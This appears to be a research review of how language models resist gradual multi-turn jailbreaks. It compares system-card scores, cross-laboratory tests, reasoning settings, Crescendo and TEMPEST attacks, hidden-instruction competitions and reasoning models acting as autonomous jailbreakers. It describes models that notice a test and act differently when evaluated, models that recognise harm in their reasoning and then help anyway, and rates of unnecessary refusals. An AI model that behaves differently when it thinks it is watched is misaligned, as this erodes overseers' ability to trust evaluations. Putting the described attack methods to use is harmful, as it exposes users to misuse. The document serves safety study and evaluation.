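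The prompt appears to cause few extra refusals for ordinary users. With it, Opus 4.8 refused 0.49% of harmless single messages on sensitive topics, compared with 0.36% without it. Fable 5.1's rate rose from zero to 0.34%. These tests used only single messages, so they don't show whether the prompt makes a model treat a long, innocent conversation about a difficult subject as suspicious.

Consumers may therefore have seen an improvement that is hard to find in the models themselves. In figures that Anthropic published with Sonnet 5, self-harm scores on claude.ai were 82% for Sonnet 4.6, 85% for Opus 4.8, 90% for Sonnet 5 and 96% for Fable 5. The API scores show no such rise in either card. An attacker who uses the API directly avoids Anthropic's instructions, though some production classifiers would still apply.

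### Evaluation awareness

Every conversation in these tests involved a simulated user, so evaluation awareness could have affected any of the scores. In Anthropic's audits, this awareness shaped a choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Fable 5.2 presumably has the same tendency.

Before releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic tried to reduce this problem by removing some parts of training that it suspected were making models more aware of tests, and it considered this partly effective. It suspected that some of the remaining awareness came from training meant to help the model think more carefully about users' motives. If so, the problem will be hard to remove, because a model needs to reason about a user's motives to notice gradual escalation, and that reasoning can also lead it to conclude that the user is part of a test.

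The rate also depends on how realistic the test is. In an earlier evaluation of whether models would take destructive actions under pressure, Opus 4.7 said it was being tested in about 9% of transcripts, compared with roughly 1% for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Inconsistencies in the simulated output of software tools usually revealed the test. Most multi-turn safety conversations have no such output, but a user who follows a written specification may seem artificial in other ways, so the rate in escalation tests could be higher or lower than in the audits.

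To estimate roughly how much awareness could affect the score, suppose awareness shapes the model's behaviour in a share *a* of conversations and always makes that behaviour appropriate. If the model also behaves appropriately in a share *u* of the rest, the measured score is *a* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

| Score when unaware (*u*) | Measured score, no awareness | Measured score, *a* = 32% | Measured score, *a* = 43% |
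|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 94% |

On these assumptions, the rise from 32% to 43% would add only about two to four points to the measured score at the lower two levels, too little to detect in most of the cards' comparisons. The effect is larger when an old model with little awareness is compared with a recent one. Two such models that were equally safe with real users, at 80%, could appear nine points apart, and the gap would be larger for weaker models.

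Awareness could also push scores down. A model that believes the user is simulated may decide that no one can come to harm and play along, as it might with fiction. It might also recognise a test and behave no differently. Without the measurement that cheema asks for, readers can't tell which way awareness has moved the multi-turn scores.

Anthropic could measure how much each model's multi-turn score depends on recognising the test by running the suites with and without an intervention it used on Opus 4.8. Its researchers inhibited that model's internal representations of being tested, and Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests and of grading appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour, though it described the trend as worth watching. However, suppressing part of a model's internal activity could also disturb its judgement in other ways.

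## OpenAI and Google models in system cards and cross-laboratory tests

Anthropic's multi-turn safety scores compare Claude models with one another. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic also ran its tests on OpenAI's models, so GPT-4o and two early reasoning models can be compared using the same method. OpenAI's recent system cards compare models from GPT-5.1 onwards. In these cards, resistance changed little up to GPT-5.6, improved sharply with GPT-6 in September 2026, and slipped during the development of GPT-6.2.

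### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*, both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with simulated users who tried over many turns to get each model to assist with misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

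The reasoning model o3 resisted harmful requests best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often, and their help included detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Gradual escalation may explain only some of these failures, because the simulated user did not always have to hide the goal. IBTimes UK reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more permissive than expected even with clearly harmful requests.

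Press accounts disagree about o4-mini. VentureBeat grouped it with o3 and the Claude 4 models as resistant to jailbreaks. Techzine, ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* and a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, placed it with the two older-style chat models. Both versions could be right, because VentureBeat combined the two companies' results and a model can resist a disguised prompt yet cooperate with a persistent user. On misuse, however, most of these accounts are unfavorable to o4-mini.

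That makes the exercise weaker evidence of progress between generations than it first appears. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini within days of each other in April 2025. Only o3 stood out among these three, so neither a recent release date nor the ability to reason was enough to make a model resistant.

Both companies warned against overinterpreting the results. They used developer APIs with some safety filters relaxed, and ETCentric notes that they did not intend to recreate real use. OpenAI said it aimed to find models' "propensities", not to assess complete threats, and Anthropic's researchers wrote that "the science of alignment evaluations is new and far from mature", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Each company also used tests it had developed in-house, which may detect weaknesses in its own models better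 than in a competitor's. The misuse results are best treated as a rough ranking of four models.

### Little change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) compares five successive flagship models on the same tests. Some tests use fixed conversations modelled on difficult examples from real traffic. Others use an adversarial simulated user that responds to the model's replies. The scores below are the share of safe responses without system-level safeguards.

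| Test, by GPT version | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour, fixed | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour, fixed | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism, fixed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Self-harm, simulated user | 90.4% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Mental health, simulated user | 75.3% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 82.0% | 99.1% |

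All five scores fell between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and only the mental health score had fully recovered by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the drops are small in absolute terms. The extremism scores, for example, are consistent with a set of 53 conversations, in which a drop from 100% to 92.5% would mean four failures. OpenAI also built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, which lowers the scores of the models those cases came from. Even so, the table does not show steady improvement over these releases.

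OpenAI's simulated-user scores look higher than Anthropic's partly because OpenAI reports the share of individual messages that comply with its policy, while Anthropic fails a whole conversation for one lapse. If lapses were independent, a model with 85.6% compliant messages would get through only 21% of ten-reply conversations without a lapse. Lapses probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true figure would be higher. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.6% on OpenAI's test does not show that it is safer than a Claude model that scores 60% on Anthropic's. These two suites also focus more on users in distress than on users trying to extract forbidden help.

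OpenAI advises against comparing scores across cards because its policies, graders and data change, so the table can't be extended back to GPT-4 with scores from older cards. Scores could also differ because of reasoning settings alone. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, to match most everyday use, while other cards tested models with more reasoning.

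To approximate real use more closely, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. On average, the new model broke OpenAI's content rules about as often as the old one. The only significant changes were a rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall in disallowed mental health responses, from 0.03% to 0.02%. This method avoids artificial users, but it is a limited test of gradual escalation. Because GPT-5.5 wrote all the earlier replies, the test can't detect whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have stopped the conversation sooner. Ordinary traffic also contains few determined attackers.

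### A test with adaptive attackers

The jailbreak test in the same card comes closest to testing gradual escalation. The attackers probe the model, adapt to its answers and escalate over the conversation, using strategies from OpenAI's internal red-teaming. OpenAI tests the model without the classifiers and other safeguards in its finished products.

The score is the "worst-case defender success rate", the percentage of cases in which the model avoids giving harmful help in all *n* of the attacker's attempts. It equals 100% minus the attack success rate over the same number of attempts, so a higher score is safer. The score falls as *n* increases.

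Allowing more attempts also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes on the score. If a model never helped an attacker but the judge wrongly marked 1% of its conversations as harmful, with independent errors, the model would score 90% over ten attempts and 61% over fifty. OpenAI acknowledges that both the model and the judge must be reliable on every attempt, and expects scores to vary more as the number of attempts grows.

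GPT-5.6 Sol performed much like GPT-5.5 on this test. The results included some regressions against earlier models. OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive" and was still changing the structure of the test. It published them as a chart without a table of figures, so small differences between models are hard to assess.

GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than its predecessor, particularly in cybersecurity, but it was not clearly more resistant to attackers who escalated gradually.

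### The improvement with GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, reports that Astra outperformed earlier models against the adaptive multi-turn attackers. OpenAI calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, added to the card on 22 September, also scored substantially higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

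This result is more convincing than a lower success rate for one familiar jailbreak, because OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. A model that had merely memorised the training attacks would have improved little against them. But OpenAI designed both groups, so they may share features that an outside attacker would not have.

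OpenAI updated Sol and Luna for ChatGPT in October, with a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Both versions outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at every attacker budget tested, according to 鲍's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. OpenAI had also trained them to use the conversation's history and context to recognise risks that no single message makes obvious. Earlier refusal training, which used short single-turn examples, had largely failed to teach this ability.

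In a related test, OpenAI evaluated Astra on sets of difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, where the user's intent can be clear from the whole conversation but typically not from any single message. Astra improved significantly on every set. It could also receive what OpenAI calls safety context, a system-level safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. This could help against an attacker who spreads a task over new chats.

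Training seems to explain the improvement better than general capability does. GPT-6 Sol was far harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two performed about equally well in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity, one important area of capability. OpenAI credits new robustness training for Astra's results, though capability may have helped that training work.

### Why the largest numbers need care

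The card's most striking figures show the share of attacks each model refused, with 95% margins of error of about five percentage points or less. The attacks were a fixed set of adversarial prompts, not conversations that adapted to the model's replies.

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
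| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The rise from 5.8% to 97.3% applies only to this set of prompts. OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts that would break earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models were expected. Two equally safe models could each refuse 90% of a large pool of attacks, but not the same 90%. If a tester kept only the attacks that broke the first model, that model would score zero and the second could score 90%.

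Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data. These prompts test whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on, but older models are still at a disadvantage if the second attacker also targeted them. The multi-turn chart is better evidence of progress, even though it has no published table, because an attacker that adapts to each target gives a fairer comparison.

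Some of the gain, at least in the smaller models, may come from refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones. OpenAI notes this possibility for Luna's higher multi-turn scores. On harmless biology questions, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unnecessary refusals 98.9% of the time, compared with 97.8% for Astra, 96.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.8% for Luna. Astra's slight increase in unnecessary refusals came with an improvement on the most dangerous biology requests, where its safe-response rate rose from 94.3% to 99.8%. Across a wider range of subjects, OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests.

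### Regression in GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, the same day as its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It had found that jailbreak resistance regressed in both new models, Astra and Sol, and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, that this change partly mitigated the problem. The card's opening summary does not specify whether the regression occurred in multi-turn conversations or single prompts, so it may not have involved gradual escalation.

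In outside testing before release, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one set of biology requests when its system-level classifiers were off, unlike GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI fixed this after SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reported it. A later model can therefore lose resistance that training gave a closely related earlier one.

Evaluation awareness also complicates the comparison. In a simulation of coding work by OpenAI's staff, written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 2.56% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.76% for GPT-6 Sol and 8.83% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. These figures come from coding tasks and count only awareness that appears in the written reasoning, so the rate in jailbreak tests could be quite different.

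In that simulation, GPT-6 Sol committed the more serious kinds of misconduct 36% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which any of the three models showed awareness, the reduction was about 37%, so awareness that the models put into words did not account for the improvement. The same check on the multi-turn attacks would be useful in future cards.

### Google's models

Google did not take part in the 2025 exchange, so comparing Gemini generations requires other tests. Nihal and colleagues found little improvement from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhang and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro far easier to lead astray than OpenAI's GPT-5 models, as did Cisco.

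The goals, attacks and judges differ across these studies, so their results can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro was better or worse than Gemini 2.0. None of the studies includes a Gemini model released after Gemini 3 Pro, so they also can't show whether Google has made an improvement comparable to the one OpenAI reports for GPT-6.

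## The same model with and without reasoning

Successive models differ in size, training data and safety training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Some models let testers turn reasoning on or off and run the same attacks both ways. In two such comparisons, reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by more than half. In other models, it raised the rate of harmful answers to single messages. Experiments with safety training suggest that the effect depends on what a model has learned to do with its reasoning.

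### How reasoning could help or hurt

A reasoning model can restate the conversation before it answers and work out what the user is trying to get. The goal of an escalating conversation may become obvious once the model considers all the requests together. If reasoning works this way, it should help more in conversations than with single messages, and most when the signs of harm are spread across messages. Longer reasoning should also help more than shorter reasoning.

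*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) argues that reasoning can also lead a model to help with a harmful request, because each step is another point at which the model can be persuaded, and a long chain can gradually lead it to a justification. If so, reasoning should make a model less safe even on single messages, and its written reasoning should sometimes identify the harm and then excuse it.

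Young raises a simpler possibility, that longer reasoning just gives a trained refusal more chances to appear. This would protect the model without making it better at detecting where the conversation was heading.

### Grok and Kimi under multi-turn attack

Cisco's test of closed models included xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, the multi-turn attack success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% and the single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. The 45-point multi-turn drop is far larger than its margin of error, which is about 12 points even if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together. The 10-point single-turn drop has a margin of about 3 points. Conley and Chang call this the cleanest contrast within any model family they tested, though they describe their study as comparative, not causal.

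Reasoning may have helped Grok track the user's intent, which would explain the larger drop in conversations, but a general rise in refusals could also explain it. Reasoning cut the single-turn success rate to 70% of its former level. If a multi-turn attack had to get past the model twice, and reasoning had the same effect each time, the success rate would fall to 0.70², or 49%, of its former level, from 88.3% to about 43.5%. This almost exactly matches Cisco's result, but only by coincidence, since the two tests used different attacks and an attacker can retry. Still, the calculation shows that a modest general rise in refusals could have a large effect over several turns, even if the model never considered earlier messages. Grok without reasoning was also weak against all five of Cisco's attack strategies, not just escalation.

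Grok was easy to break with reasoning on, the only setting in which Zhang and colleagues tested it. Crescendo succeeded on 49.7% of their goals, and CrescendoX, their stronger combined attack, succeeded on 81.1%. Across the 21 models they compared, having reasoning on was a poor predictor of resistance. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested without reasoning, was the hardest to break with each of the three attacks they used, while CrescendoX succeeded on 88.7% of goals against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano with reasoning on.

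The other multi-turn comparison comes from Young's repeat of TEMPEST. The attack succeeded on 97 of 100 requests to Moonshot's Kimi K2 and on 42 of 100 to Kimi K2 Thinking, a drop of 55 percentage points with a margin of error of about 10.

Young also reports that the average number of turns to a jailbreak rose from 1.6 to 17.2. These averages equal the number of stored attacker messages (156 and 1,721) divided by all 100 requests, so the higher one includes the 58 requests that never succeeded. Each branch of the search could last at most five turns, so 17.2 can't be the length of a typical conversation. The 1.6 is more informative because it means most attacks on the standard model worked within the first message or two. Much of the 55-point difference must then come from Kimi K2 Thinking rejecting early messages that the standard model accepted. Rejecting them is useful protection, but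 it is weak evidence that reasoning helps a model detect gradual drift.

The search may also have stopped too early on Kimi K2 Thinking. It sent that model an average of 28 messages per request, compared with 80 for GPT-OSS 120B, which complied more often. TEMPEST drops low-scoring branches, so a run of flat refusals could end a search that a more persistent attacker would have continued.

Differences in training could explain part of both results. Young describes the two Kimi models as sharing an architecture, a parameter count and training data, but gives no evidence that the training data was the same. Moonshot offers them as separate models, and the extra training that taught one to reason could also have changed what it refuses. The Grok comparison is better controlled because Cisco changed one setting on one model, but xAI may have trained the two modes on different examples. Neither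 study reports whether reasoning also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Two comparisons are a small sample, and neither involves a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The two studies also didn't give a single-turn attacker as many tries as the multi-turn one, so they can't show how much of the attackers' success came from the conversation and how much from repetition. A more direct test would send complete conversations, and then their last messages alone, to the same model with reasoning on and off. Kumarappan and Mujoo measured the effect of history this way, but didn't switch reasoning on and off. If reasoning helps a model keep track of the user's intent, the earlier messages should add less to the attacker's success when reasoning is on.

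### Single messages to Qwen3 and Pangu

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found the opposite effect in Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. It tested three sizes of Qwen3, with thinking on and off, on about 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, a public collection.

| Model | Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Cisco, multi-turn | 88.30% | 43.47% |
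| Grok 4.1 Fast | Cisco, single-turn | 34.15% | 23.98% |
| Kimi K2 / Kimi K2 Thinking | TEMPEST | 97% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | WildJailbreak queries | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | WildJailbreak queries | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | WildJailbreak queries | 30.9% | 41.5% |

All the figures are rates of successful attacks or harmful answers, so lower is safer. With 2,000 queries per setting, the margin of error for a difference is about 3 points. The 14-billion-parameter model's increase barely exceeds that margin, but the 32-billion-parameter model's increase of almost 11 points is well above it.

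*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* reports larger declines. Thinking lowered the safety rate of Qwen3 8B from 75.6% to 52.0% and that of Pangu 7B, a small model from Huawei, from 99.8% to 75.0%. The thinking versions also lost more of their safety under jailbreak attacks. Adding worked examples to the prompt made them even less safe with every system prompt tested.

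A single message has no history to restate, so reasoning has less opportunity to help. But this can't fully explain why Qwen3 differs from the other two models, since reasoning also protected Grok against single messages and Kimi K2 Thinking against opening messages. The models must also differ in some relevant way, most likely in their training.

Qwen3's two modes share the same parameters, but it learned them from different examples. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Alibaba fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on a mixture of examples with and without thinking, then used the larger models to teach both modes to the smaller ones. Switching thinking off inserts an empty thinking section, which the model has learned to follow with a direct answer. If the examples without thinking contained more or firmer refusals, Qwen3 would be safer with thinking off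 even if reasoning itself did no harm.

### More reasoning about a hidden goal

Varying the amount of reasoning avoids some of the problems of switching it on and off. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) varied it in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, which have low, medium and high reasoning settings. They split each of 100 harmful AdvBench requests into fragments, none of which stated the whole goal, then asked a neutral question that required the model to combine them. In some versions, they scattered the fragments through old books.

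The table shows how often GPT-OSS 120B did not fulfill the harmful goal. Text length is in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

| Text around the fragments | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| Up to 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

More reasoning made the model safer and helped most when the fragments were far apart, as one would expect if reasoning helps a model infer the user's goal. The test resembles gradual escalation in that the harm is clear only from several fragments together. But the fragments all arrive in one message, the model has not yet complied with any request, and no attacker adapts to its replies.

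The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-OSS 20B suggests that extra reasoning did more to help the model notice harm than to make it act on what it noticed. In texts of 16,000 tokens, the model put the goal together but failed to recognise it as harmful in 72.7% of its responses at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. Responses that warned about the harm but helped anyway fell less sharply, from 20.3% to 10.0%, so their share of all unsafe responses rose from 22% to 43%. Anthropic's reviewers described the same gap between recognising harm and refusing to help in several Claude models.

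GPT-OSS 20B had little difficulty combining the fragments. When Fu and colleagues gave it harmless goals split up in the same way, it reconstructed 95% to 100% of them. With harmful goals in the longest texts, it avoided full compliance only 40% to 53% of the time. They caution that their analysis of the reasoning does not prove that better recognition caused the improvement, because greater effort may also change how a model corrects itself or phrases its answer.

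Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Hy-MultiTurn*, a test of long, harmless conversations in Chinese. Thinking raised the scores of all five models they tested with and without it, by 7.1 to 14.0 points. Of the six skills they measured, thinking helped least with a harmless counterpart to refusal. The conversation sets a condition for some action, such as quarantining a batch of medicine, and the user later asks for the action although the condition hasn't been met.

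Being good at inferring a hidden goal also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist a persistent attacker. When the fragmented requests came without any surrounding text, Kimi K2 Thinking avoided fulfilling 51% to 65% of them, depending on how the fragments fitted together, while GPT-OSS 120B avoided 90% to 93%. Under TEMPEST, however, Kimi K2 Thinking was the harder of the two to break. The two tests used different requests and judges, but the results make it less likely that Kimi K2 Thinking's resistance comes mainly from inferring what the user wants.

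### Safety training on models that always reason

If training determines how a model uses its reasoning, changing the training should change the results even when the model always reasons. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, published in April 2026, tested this with small versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the original's outputs. The researchers ran Crescendo on each model before and after three kinds of safety training, which differ mainly in the reasoning in their training examples.

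- SafeChain uses R1's own reasoning, after a safety model has filtered out harmful examples.
- STAR-1 uses 1,000 carefully selected examples in which the reasoning refers to safety policies.
- R1-ALT, the paper's own method, uses 1,000 examples with a fixed order of reasoning. The model states the problem, judges whether the request is harmful, and only then either refuses or works on an answer.

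The table shows the compliance rate, the share of ten tasks on which Crescendo obtained the harmful content.

| Model size | No safety training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | R1-ALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 40% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 8 billion | 50% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 14 billion | 60% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 60% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Average | 52.5% | 32.5% | 22.5% | 15.0% |

Every model in the table reasons before it answers, but their average compliance rates range from 15.0% to 52.5%. R1-ALT's training examples were single queries with responses, but the effect of the training carried over to conversations. The researchers report that the R1-ALT models tended to refuse when the questions began to turn towards the harmful goal, while the others answered the intermediate questions and completed the task.

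The paper's explanation supports the idea that a model's own reasoning can lead it to help with harmful requests. The researchers asked reasoning models and ordinary chat models to label queries as harmful or harmless, and both did so almost perfectly, but only the reasoning models gave harmful answers at a high rate. The researchers attribute this to training in mathematics and programming, which teaches a model to understand a problem and then solve it without first deciding whether it should. Telling the models to consider the user's intent first did not fix this. In one example, a model reasoned that a sexist email about a colleague would be unethical and illegal, then wrote it because the user had asked.

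*When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (Kasu, Lukas and Poppi) reports the same failure in 450 multi-turn dialogues with three small reasoning models. Sometimes a model noted a violation in its reasoning and then committed it in the visible answer. A model could also settle on an unsafe answer and repeat it for the rest of the conversation, so an attacker would need only one early success.

The Crescendo results come from one run of ten tasks per model, so each task counts for 10 percentage points. Across all four model sizes, the attack succeeded 21 times out of 40 without safety training and 6 times with R1-ALT, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It succeeded 9 times with STAR-1, but the difference from R1-ALT is well within the margin of error. The tasks come from the original Crescendo paper. Some are mild, and no model produced the drug recipe, the most dangerous task.

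STAR-1 is also less protected than its two perfect scores suggest. An attack that fails in all ten tries could still have a true success rate of up to about 30%. When Fu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter STAR-1 model with their fragmented requests, it fulfilled 45% of them, compared with 66% for the same model without the safety training.

Some of the improvement came from general caution. The untrained models of these four sizes refused less than 1% of a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, while R1-ALT refused 11% to 32% and STAR-1 refused 10% to 30%. Tripling R1-ALT's training examples cut its refusal rate to 2.4% at the two smaller sizes without making it less safe on single messages. The researchers did not repeat the Crescendo test on those versions.

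An attacker can also target the reasoning itself. Young cites H-CoT, an attack that cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2% by exploiting the reasoning a model displays to the user. TEMPEST does not target reasoning, so Young warns that the protection measured in Kimi K2 Thinking may not hold against attackers who adapt to reasoning models.

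## More capable models as targets and as attackers

Newer models reason before they answer, and they also know more and score higher on most benchmarks. People once thought greater capability might solve the problem, because a smart enough model would understand the situation and nobody could get it to give harmful answers. Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, recalled this view in the 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies had not seen evidence that capability was the main reason models had become harder to jailbreak. Rising capability also affects attackers, who can use the newer models themselves.

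### Benchmark scores and resistance

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for 9.7% of the variation in resistance. Guessing a model's resistance from its GPQA score would give a typical error only about 5% smaller than guessing the average for every model.

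Davies described the trend as slightly positive, with more capable models a bit more resistant; R² alone doesn't show the direction. The corresponding correlation is √0.097, or 0.31. If the comparison covers all 19 models the researchers attacked, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.17 to 0.67. That range includes no relationship and a moderate one, but not a very close one.

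The attacks come from a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan AI in spring 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (models that can use tools such as email) to break their operators' rules. The researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on the 19 models. The R² therefore describes resistance to a fixed set of attacks, not to an attacker who adapts. Much of the competition also had little to do with escalation. Instructions hidden in material the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for messages sent to it directly.

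Capability and resistance are only loosely related across individual models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in resistance. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability benchmarks, but it was not proportionally more resistant.

A later competition allows the same comparison with live attacks. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant hidden instructions for 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31 (R² = 0.096, almost exactly the institute's figure). With only 13 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

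Capability predicted resistance to attacks somewhat better among models from the same developer. Among the Claude 4.5 models, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Opus, 1.0% on Sonnet and 1.3% on Haiku, the least capable. Capability was a poor predictor across developers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. Each attempt used a single injected text, so their study can't show whether the same holds for gradual escalation.

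They also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. These worked 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because the set includes attacks that participants had developed against the older one. Still, the drop is large, and both Cisco and Zhang and colleagues found Gemini 3 Pro easy to lead astray in conversation. A new generation can evidently become much better at ignoring hidden instructions while remaining weak against a persistent user.

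### Safety scores that measure capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety benchmarks measure safety or just general ability. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, weighting the benchmarks to separate the models as much as possible. The score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by this score.

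Scores on older robustness tests correlated with model capability at 0.46 to 0.82. These tests add typos, paraphrases or misleading wording to a question and check whether the model still answers correctly, so they mostly measure how well a model reads. One of them, AdvGLUE, had a correlation of 0.66, and the unaltered questions it was built from already had a correlation of 0.62.

The correlations in the jailbreak tests had the opposite sign. The table below compares them with those from the two competitions. A positive correlation means more capable models resisted better.

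| Attacks | Models | Correlation of capability with resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attacks from 2025, replayed | 19 | +0.31 |
| Hidden instructions, live competition | 13 | +0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by people, replayed | 26 | −0.31 |
| TAP, an automated search for a working prompt, replayed | 26 | −0.43 |
| GCG, an optimised string of characters, replayed | 26 | −0.28 |

With 26 models, a correlation must reach about 0.39 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the TAP result does. The 2024 data are therefore weak evidence that more capable models of that period were easier to jailbreak, but good evidence that they were not much harder to jailbreak.

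Ren and colleagues suggest that static tests are more open to safetywashing than dynamic attacks, but their data on language models support a narrower conclusion. The jailbreak sets were static too, because other researchers had prepared the attacks in advance and nobody adapted them to the 26 models. The jailbreak tests differ from the older tests in the behaviour they measure. A model does well on the older tests by answering correctly, which ability helps with directly, and on the jailbreak tests by refusing, which a model can do or not do at any level of ability.

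### Reasoning models as attackers

These comparisons all concern the target's capability. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) studied models as attackers in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, published in *Nature Communications*. They gave four reasoning models instructions and a harmful goal, then let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models without further human involvement. The 70 goals covered seven categories, including cybercrime and weapons. Three models rated each reply from 0 to 5, and only a detailed answer that a layperson could follow earned a 5. Two of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker as well.

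The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the top rating of 5. The results for individual targets are more useful, and the figures for seven of the nine are below. They count a goal as achieved if any of the four attackers obtained a 5.

| Target | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |
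| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
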